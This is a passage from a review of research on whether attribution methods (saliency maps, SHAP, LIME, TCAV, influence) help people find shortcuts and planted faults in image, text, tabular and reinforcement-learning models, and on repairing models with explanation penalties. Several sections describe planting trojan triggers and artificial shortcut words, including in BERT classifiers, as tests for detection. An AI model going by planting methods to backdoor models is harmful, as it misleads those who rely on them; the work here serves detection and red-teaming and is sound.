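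Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute what the ideal map should show. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on either the backgrounds or the animals alone. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the network can rely on the background, but doesn't show that it ignores the animal, so a map that highlighted the dog may have been correct.

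In the 2020 study, 54 people also acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions and maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. With gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for the model with the shortcut. The medians were the same with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

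Ratings of the shortcut model varied widely, and some participants recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly. The model with wrong labels, for example, received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. Participants rejected these models mainly because the predictions were wrong, so the maps mattered most for the shortcut model, where most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected area.

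### Known and unknown shortcuts

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on the background of an image knows what to check in an explanation. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify ten breeds of dog. In each task, they tied one of three shortcuts to a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every pre-puberty image in the bone-age data carried the tag.

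They verified each fault with a "spurious score". For a shortcut *c* and the class *j* that it accompanied in training, the score is

$$\text{score}(c,j)=P\bigl[f(x\text{ with }c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

where *f*(*x*) is the class that the model predicts for image *x*. Suppose the model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and 180 of them switch to pre-puberty when the researchers add the tag. The score is then 0.90. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a shortcut, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. This is better proof than accuracy on empty backgrounds because it shows that the shortcut overrides the rest of the image.

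The researchers then compared explanations in four ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known shortcut}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{faulty}}(x_c),\,G\bigr)\\
\text{unknown shortcut}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\,E_{\text{normal}}(x)\bigr)\\
\text{false alarm, model against model}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{normal}}(x_c),\,E_{\text{faulty}}(x_c)\bigr)\\
\text{false alarm, model against ideal}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{normal}}(x_c),\,G\bigr)
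\end{aligned}$$

Here *E* is the explanation from the faulty or the normal model, *x* is an image without the shortcut, *x_c* is the same image with the shortcut added, and *G* is an ideal map that gives all the importance to the shortcut. For saliency maps, the similarity *S* is again SSIM. A useful method should score high on the first measure and low on the other three. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for bone age and the tag were as follows.

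| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, model against model | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, model against ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the tag was present, the faulty model's maps showed it fairly well. But the normal model did not use the tag, and its maps matched the ideal map almost as closely. The gap between the two models was only 0.09 to 0.21. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). So a bright tag on a map is poor evidence that the model relies on the tag, and the engineer still needs to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

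These scores do not measure how often a reader would wrongly reject a sound model, so they are not false-alarm rates. Some of the similarity may also come from blank areas, because the bone-age maps were faint and the ideal map is empty outside the tag. Other studies report similar results, though. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models and pairs of inputs and found that some methods were more prone than others to highlight unimportant features. *Feature salience* (2026), which used planted watermarks and changes in lightness, concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is about the label.

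The blurred background was much harder to detect. Even on blurred images, the faulty bone-age model's maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the ideal. Another appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The 2022 study also tested two other types of explanation. One, concept activation (TCAV), revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test showed no difference between the faulty and normal models. Unlike saliency maps, TCAV did not wrongly suggest that normal models relied on the tag.

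Influence methods worked for all three shortcuts when the test image contained the shortcut. The training images they ranked highest contained it more often for the faulty model than for a model without the fault. But these images also came more often from the same class as the test image, which people usually take as a sign of a good model, so an engineer who looked only at the classes would have trusted the faulty model more.

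### How strong is the evidence on unknown shortcuts?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably detect a shortcut the user did not know about. The scores for saliency maps support this conclusion less than they appear to. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on the unknown-shortcut measure, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the faulty and normal models gave quite different maps even for images without the tag. Only guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the two models.

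That difference would not help an engineer with a suspect model much, because they would have no normal version to compare it with. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the fault. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might disagree just as much, and the results tables do not include that comparison. A score of 0.37 therefore doesn't show whether the fault is visible.

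The measure also assumes that the engineer sees only untagged images. In practice, held-out data from the same source would have the tag on every pre-puberty image, so anyone who opened a few would see it. The engineer would then have to recognise that the highlighted tag is a problem, and a test with people would measure this better.

The researchers ran such a test with 200 people, who rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale as in 2020. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

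| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had no warning did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the methods, and among those who were warned, only the TCAV group did. The explanations still had an effect. Among people who had no warning, every explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the researchers report these effects as statistically significant. The SmoothGrad and TCAV groups also rated the faulty model a point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. Influential images lowered the ratings of both models, which suggests that they made people more cautious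 in general rather than helping them detect the fault.

A drop of one point could be useful if it prompted an engineer to run further tests, but a company that released every model rated 3 or higher would still release the faulty one. The participants also differed from the engineers who would normally do this job. Only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

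### Forcing the model to use the planted feature

To answer their own objection, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and randomly reassigned the labels, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A model could do better than guessing only by using the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on test images.

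An accurate map for one of these models should put almost all its importance inside the altered region. For a region *F* and attributions *s_i*, the share is

$$\text{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

SHAP did best of the five methods tested, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. A map of random numbers would have scored 40%, so SHAP got only about halfway from chance to a perfect score. Its performance also varied a lot with the type of alteration. It did better on larger watermarks, so it helped least with the smaller ones that an engineer is most likely to overlook.

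Saliency maps were also weaker on absent features. If a model classifies an image as negative because it lacks a watermark, the correct map would highlight where the watermark would have been. The maps highlighted that place less reliably than they highlighted a watermark that was present, so an engineer who looked only at negative images could easily miss the fault.

In a further experiment, the original labels remained partly informative, so the birds' appearance still helped predict the correct answer. Suppose the birds' appearance alone allows 80% accuracy, the watermark alone allows 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The watermark adds 50 points if it is considered first and 20 if it is considered after the birds' appearance. Its Shapley value is the average, 35 points, which is 70% of the 50 points gained. As the birds' appearance became more informative, SHAP attributed less to the watermark,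 as it should. Its attributions did not show this pattern for the other alterations.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it to inspect a real model. The engineer trains a model that is certain to rely on a known artefact, then checks whether the method highlights that artefact. A hospital worried about scanner marks could run this test on its own X-rays, which would be more informative than a published benchmark on birds.

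### Planted words in text

For text classifiers, the choice of method and its settings can matter even more. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word always indicated a positive label and another a negative one. In a harder version, both words appeared and their order determined the label. In a third, a word indicated a label only if a certain other word was also present.

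A comparison of two models confirmed that one had learned the planted shortcut. That model, trained on the altered data, was almost 100% accurate on test sentences whose labels followed the planted rule. The other, trained on the original data, scored 50% on the same sentences, so nothing else in them could have predicted the label. Training on the altered data lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, too little for most engineers to suspect a fault.

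The researchers then measured how many of the shortcut's *k* words appeared among the *k* highest-ranked words of each sentence, averaged over the test set *D*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

The table gives the results on short film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of model that reads a sentence word by word.

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
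|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of vector | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. These models represent each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. The engineer has to reduce it to a single score. If the list is (3, −3), its mean is 0 but its length is 4.2, because the mean lets large positive and negative values cancel. Using the mean instead of the length was alone enough to reduce precision on BERT from nearly perfect to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this choice also explains why an earlier study failed to find single-word shortcuts, with an accuracy of only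 12–13%.

No method was best for both models. Gradient length was the most accurate for BERT but often found only one word of a pair for the LSTM. With toxic comments and an ordered pair, an engineer would have had to read an average of 13 words down the LSTM's ranking to find both. A method that passes a test on one type of model may therefore fail on another. The comparison used a single training run for each model, so small differences in the table mean little.

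The test is also easier than real debugging. The planted words do not exist in normal English, so anyone who read a few altered sentences would notice them even without an explanation, and every test sentence contained the shortcut. Idahl and colleagues argue that a realistic planted fault should look natural and that experimenters should measure how quickly people find it. They describe a shortcut by its coverage, the share of examples that contain it, and its productivity, the share of those examples that have their most common label.

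The "movie" shortcut that Idahl and colleagues planted had a productivity of 100% in the training data but very low coverage. A single highlighted "movie" in a film review would not look strange, so an engineer would probably need to see at least two to notice the problem. A random sample of 20 sentences has only about a 14% chance of including that many, even if the explanation method works perfectly. Idahl and colleagues suggest grouping similar explanations, as SpRAy does for heat maps, to make rare patterns easier to find.

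### Triggers that are missing from the data

Some faults appear only when an input contains a feature that the engineer's data lack. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults, called trojans, in a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the network classify a photograph as a bullfrog. Four were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork, which often made the network classify the photograph as a cicada. About one in 3,000 training images was altered for each patch or style. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

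The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the patch, an advantage that an engineer would not have. They measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

They then tried feature synthesis, which doesn't need images containing the trigger. These methods generate a picture or patch that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that it will resemble the trigger. The researchers showed the results of nine methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better than chance, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked reliably for the visual styles. Combining all nine gave the highest score, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

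Real debugging can be harder or easier than this test. An engineer has no list of eight options that includes the right one, and Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers tend to have a stronger effect than natural faults, which makes them easier to find. But an engineer can test a suspected trigger by pasting it into new images, which the participants could not do.

### Leaked columns in tables

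The simulations with noise columns tested whether SHAP could reveal overfitting in tabular models. Researchers have paid less attention to leaks and shortcuts in tabular data than to those in images and text, and even after recent benchmarks, much is still unknown about how well explanation methods detect them.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a rival attribution method, compares it with SHAP on artificial tables that mix informative columns with noise. The benchmark takes the correct attributions from the formula that generated the labels rather than from the trained network, so if the network had memorised some noise, a SHAP value that correctly reflected this would count as an error. For the nonlinear tables, the benchmark also defines importance by the effect of tiny changes in a feature, which SHAP does not measure. A low score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether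 SHAP would help an engineer find a fault.

*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) tested integrated gradients more directly by planting leaked columns in databases of linked tables. The models were large pretrained networks that predict from a set of labelled examples without retraining. Integrated gradients often ranked the leaked columns near the top, but an engineer also needs a threshold for deciding which columns to remove. In one task, the threshold flagged two of the three leaked columns with no false alarms but missed the third, a numerical stand-in for the label. In other tasks, it flagged many original columns.

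In one task, the leaks did serious harm, but removing the flagged columns restored only part of the lost performance because these false alarms included many useful columns. In some runs, the leaks had done little damage and the removal made the predictions worse. The study recommends a second check for highly ranked columns, in which the engineer removes a column and measures the effect.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes judging explanations by the repairs they lead to. A language model would act as the programmer, using explanations to diagnose and fix faulty agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The proposal has no results yet, and a language model may not use explanations the way a human engineer would.

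## What people find when they read explanations

The tests on planted faults mostly used a formula to compare explanations with a known answer. In practice a person has to read the explanation, and readers can miss a fault that the attribution shows correctly. If a method highlights a shortcut in 90% of the models that have one, and readers recognise the problem in half of those cases, the inspection catches only 45% of the faulty models. Experiments that measure how often readers recognise a fault have produced widely varying results.

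### Wolves and huskies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports the best-known experiment, which was a success. The researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

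Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

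| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no separate control group, so some of the change may come from looking at the pictures twice. Nearly half the students also spotted the fault from the two mistakes before they saw any explanation. An engineer whose held-out wolf pictures were all taken in snow would have no such mistakes to look at. And because the students never judged a sound classifier, the experiment can't show how often LIME would have made them distrust one.

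### Data scientists with SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) set a task much closer to an engineer's work. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a census dataset, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and a tool for inspecting the model. Five participants used SHAP on boosted trees, and six used a generalised additive model, which they could read directly as graphs. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

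| Problem | How it appeared | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into four wide ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
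| Too few cases | A request for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

General knowledge was enough for the last two. For the first four, participants had to notice something odd in the data or the plots. They did so in only 11 of 44 cases, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted and the questions named the relevant feature. No group worked without a tool, so the study does not show whether the plots helped.

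The plots correctly showed a jump in predicted income at age 38. One participant said they didn't know why it was there but decided it made sense. Another compared average ages, found they agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The agreement showed only that the model had accurately learned the faulty data. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

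Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal plots. The others saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable. But they did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or how many people voiced suspicions. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

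Many participants misread the plots. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured in a plot of one prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for a plot of overall importance. Around half did not understand the axis at all, and often mistook the score for the label or the model's prediction. People read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort. Those with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

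### When visible workings hide a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a very simple model avoids these misunderstandings. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions.

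The important test used an artificial apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they knew about the model.

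Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they showed half of the 800 participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people depart further from the model's prediction, and among those who received it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference. Without the message, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model's prediction.

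The participants were laypeople correcting a single price, which is a different task from deciding whether to release a model. The researchers had used the $350,000 coefficient to work out where the model would fail, and they designed the apartment to produce that failure. Seeing how the model worked helped them because they were looking for a weakness.

### A game-playing agent that could not see its own ship

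Explanations helped far more in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained two agents to play the video game Space Invaders and kept one from seeing its own ship. The two agents scored almost equally well, and watching them play was not enough to tell them apart.

The 60 participants, none of them machine-learning experts, watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and which of four objects it could not see. They answered again after studying 20 moments from the games with explanations. For 30 participants, a generative network redrew the screen, changing it just enough for the agent to choose a different action. The flawed agent's ship never moved in these pictures, which was the clue to its malfunction. The other 30 saw a real frame, the closest match among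 25 million in which the agent had acted differently.

| Participants out of 30 | Redrawn screens: before | Redrawn screens: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the sound agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the exact flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

With redrawn screens, correct identification rose from 57% to 90%. Practice alone cannot explain the gain, because the group shown real frames also took a second look at the same moments and did not improve. That group's fall from 19 to 14 may be due to chance (p = 0.14), but participants often found the real frames confusing, since many differed from the original in irrelevant ways, such as having extra aliens.

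The conditions were favourable because participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty and chose the cause from a list of four. Olson and colleagues also adjusted the generator for the flawed agent to make the changes easy to see. An engineer who did not know which agent was flawed could not do this.

### Choosing the examples

One reason for the different results is the choice of examples. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a method called submodular pick for choosing a small set that covers as many important features as possible. It first computes an explanation for every example and then scores features and sets of examples as follows:

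$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|},\qquad c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V:\ |w_{ij}|>0\bigr]\,I_j$$

Here *w_ij* is the weight of feature *j* in the explanation of example *i*, *I_j* is the feature's overall importance, and *c*(*V*) is the total importance of the features that appear at least once in the set *V*. The method repeatedly adds to *V* the example that raises *c*(*V*) the most.

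Suppose that "great" has a weight of 1 in the explanations of 400 film reviews, and the planted shortcut "movie" has a weight of 1 in 33. Their importances are 20 and 5.7. Once the selected set contains a review with "great", a second one adds nothing for that word, but the first review with "movie" adds 5.7. A rare shortcut is therefore more likely to appear in this set than in a random sample. It can still be left out if the reader looks at only a few reviews and many other words are more common.

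Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from headers and author names, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. In each condition, 100 members of the public compared explanations from the two side by side and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They mostly chose correctly, and did so more often when submodular pick had selected the posts than when the selection was random. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. But the comparison was easier than ordinary debugging, because an engineer seldom has a cleaned version to compare with the suspect model.

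Explanations may also be hardest to use where the model is wrong, which is where someone looking for faults needs the most help. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), about 100 non-experts judged predictions with the help of similar examples. Choosing those examples with a new method instead of ordinary nearest neighbours cut the average time per prediction from 15.68 to 12.93 seconds. With either method, people rated the examples as more helpful for correct predictions (4.33 to 4.42) than for wrong ones (3.11 to 3.27).

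### Hypotheses and follow-up questions

Readers who already suspect a problem know what to look for. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study said the output was hard to judge without a hypothesis and wanted to ask the tool follow-up questions. The Space Invaders players had four possible causes to choose from. In the 200-person study of dog-breed models, by contrast, a general warning about shortcuts led people to reject the faulty model only if they also saw concept scores.

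An interface can list a model's concepts and ask people to judge each one, so that they also consider concepts they would not have suspected. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked individual concepts in image models as spurious or not in six debugging sessions. Six sessions are too few to estimate how often people would catch a fault this way.

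Letting people query a model themselves has produced mixed results. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* reviews several studies, including one of ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search for specific behaviour in a game-playing agent. People who watched a fixed selection of clips started with more correct hypotheses than ASQ-IT's users, who did better only after several rounds of checking. In another study, people who could edit an agent's inputs often did not know where to begin. Showing people a good selection of examples before letting them query the model may work best, although none of these studies tested that combination.

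### What the control group sees

An explanation can help for reasons unrelated to its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps of the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over the model's prediction alone, while heat maps of random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so most of the benefit may have come from something other than which words were highlighted, such as closer reading.

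*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tests Shapley explanations with analysts using a stricter design. Every analyst reviews some cases with explanations and some without, in random order and with the same screen layout. The study compares accuracy, confidence and time, so it can detect whether explanations raise analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

An engineer without SHAP can still look at other evidence, so the control group should have some too. The two-sentence message about the unusual apartment helped more than the coefficients did. In the husky experiment, a list of errors by background would have shown that the model was right on all eight pictures with the usual backgrounds and wrong on both pictures with unusual ones. None of the four main experiments gave a control group such a list. However, someone has to think of sorting the pictures by background first, and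 an explanation that highlights the snow could suggest it.

### The most an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic account can show how much improvement is possible in the first place. They treat debugging as a choice among repaired models. The unknown is the set of true labels in new data, and the payoff is the chosen model's accuracy on those data. The best expected payoff for someone who sees the information *V* is

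$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *a* is the repaired model, *s* the true labels and *u* the accuracy. If *X* stands for the inputs, *Ŷ* for the predictions and *Z* for an explanation computed from them, then

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}-R_{X\cup\hat Y}=0$$

Applied to debugging, their result about ideal reasoners means that explanations cannot raise test accuracy above what such a reasoner could achieve with the inputs and predictions alone.

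SHAP values can still be informative to an engineer. In the example of the broker and office flags, they distinguished three models that made the same predictions for every real loan. The engineer could also tell those models apart by running them on altered loans, as SHAP does, so the explanation would mainly save work in that case.

Guo and colleagues measure the room for improvement in three ways. The theoretical value is the gain from using all the available information perfectly instead of making the same choice every time. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people do not already achieve unaided. The behavioural value is the change in people's performance when they receive the explanation.

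Suppose the lender's engineers must decide whether to drop the broker code, and that the code is a shortcut in 30% of such models. If it is a shortcut, next year's accuracy will be 80% with the code and 86% without it. If it is sound, accuracy will be 88% with the code and 85% without it.

| How the engineers decide | Expected accuracy next year |
|---|---|
| Always keep the code | 85.6% |
| Without explanations, they find half the shortcuts | 86.5% |
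| With explanations, they find 80% but also drop the code from 10% of sound models | 86.8% |
| Perfect use of the information, assuming it reveals every shortcut | 87.4% |

The theoretical value is 1.8 percentage points and the human-complementary value is 0.9, but the explanations add only 0.3. Finding more shortcuts adds about 0.5 points, and the false alarms subtract 0.2. Reporting only the rise in detection from 50% to 80% would make the tool look much more useful than it is.

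The method can also show in advance that a study is unlikely to find a benefit. In an experiment where people judged the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. Average accuracy changed by −2 to +1 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation and the dataset. A pilot with people working unaided would have shown how little there was to gain.

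### Scoring explanations by an AI agent's repairs

EvalXRL is the still untested benchmark that *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposed in August 2026, in which an AI coding agent repairs faulty reinforcement-learning agents. The coding agent would receive the source code and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair restores:

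$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Each *P* is performance on the task, and the benchmark limits the main score to between 0 and 1. If the clean agent earns 100 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is 0.75. The same coding agent would also attempt the repair without an explanation method. If that attempt reached 70 points, for a score of 0.50, the explanations would get credit for only the remaining 0.25. In a further control, the coding agent would receive a plain description of the fault, to separate the difficulty of finding the fault from that of fixing it.

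One planned fault makes an agent short-sighted in a treasure-collecting game by setting its discount factor, which controls how much it values future rewards, to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A 10-point treasure five steps away then counts for only 0.02 points, while a 1-point treasure one step away counts for 0.3, so the agent goes for the smaller treasure. A coding agent might notice the 0.3 in the source code, so the control without explanations matters. In audits of language models, tools that do well in isolation have often failed to help an AI agent.

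The benchmark's designers expect different explanation methods to help with different faults. They also expect at least one combination of method and fault where the repair is worse with the explanation than without it. They would also report negative scores to detect such harm.

A good score might partly reflect how well someone wrote the method's instructions, or bugs that the language model memorized in training. The designers argue that if a method doesn't help an AI agent, it is unlikely to help a person. That is doubtful for heat maps, because people can take in a picture at a glance, while a coding agent may receive the same values as a long table. The designers suggest comparing the agent's verdicts with those of about 12 people with software-engineering experience.

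## Repairing models by penalising attributions, and the results on images

An engineer who has confirmed a shortcut still has to remove it and check that the new model does better where the shortcut fails. With tabular data, the simplest repair is to drop the feature and retrain, as the lender's engineer could do with the broker code. An image has no such column to delete, because a copyright tag is a group of pixels whose position may vary from picture to picture. The engineer can instead change the data, for example by erasing the tag or pasting it onto pictures of other classes, or keep the data as it is and add an explanation penalty to the training loss.

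### The explanation penalty

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the general form as

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(X),y\bigr)}_{\text{task loss}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}\bigl(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\text{expl}_X\bigr)}_{\text{explanation loss}}$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, expl_θ(X) for its explanations and expl_X for the explanations a person wants. The number λ sets how much the explanations count, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

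The best-known version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It uses input gradients as the explanation. A person fills in a table of marks, with *A_nd* = 1 if feature *d* should not matter for example *n* and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

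where *ŷ_nk* is the predicted probability of class *k*. The middle term grows when small changes to a marked feature would move the predicted probabilities, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant features, because a sound model's gradients can be close to zero when it is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since people make mistakes when they mark images.

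Not every example needs to be marked, which saves time. In a test on small artificial images that a model could classify by either of two rules, about 1,000 images (5% of the data) had to be marked to switch the model from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some of the marked images.

### A linear example

Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is a sound feature and *x*₂ is a shortcut that equals *x*₁ on every training example. On those examples the prediction is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁, so only the sum of the weights affects the fit. If the best sum is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the training data and held-out data from the same source equally well. The gradient of the prediction with respect to *x*₂ is *w*₂, so penalising its square adds λ*w*₂² to the loss. Any positive λ then selects *w*₂ = 0 and *w*₁ = 1. If the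 shortcut later reverses, so that *x*₂ = −*x*₁, this model is still right, whereas the one with weights (0.5, 0.5) predicts zero for every example.

Shortcuts are seldom exact copies of a sound feature, and often they predict the training labels better. Suppose the shortcut equals the label in training, while the sound feature is the label plus independent noise. If the label has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, minimising the mean squared error plus λ*w*₂² gives

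$$w_1=\frac{1}{1+0.25+0.25/\lambda},\qquad w_2=\frac{0.25}{\lambda}\,w_1$$

| Repair | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Squared error, same source | Squared error, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Shortcut dropped | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Here the penalty competes with the task loss, and any reduction in the model's reliance on the shortcut raises the error on held-out data. An engineer who chose the penalty's weight, λ, by held-out error would therefore set it to zero. Ross and colleagues knew of this problem and recommend raising λ until the task loss and the explanation loss are about equally large. In their test, a λ that was off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger one reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

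### Shortcuts inside the permitted region

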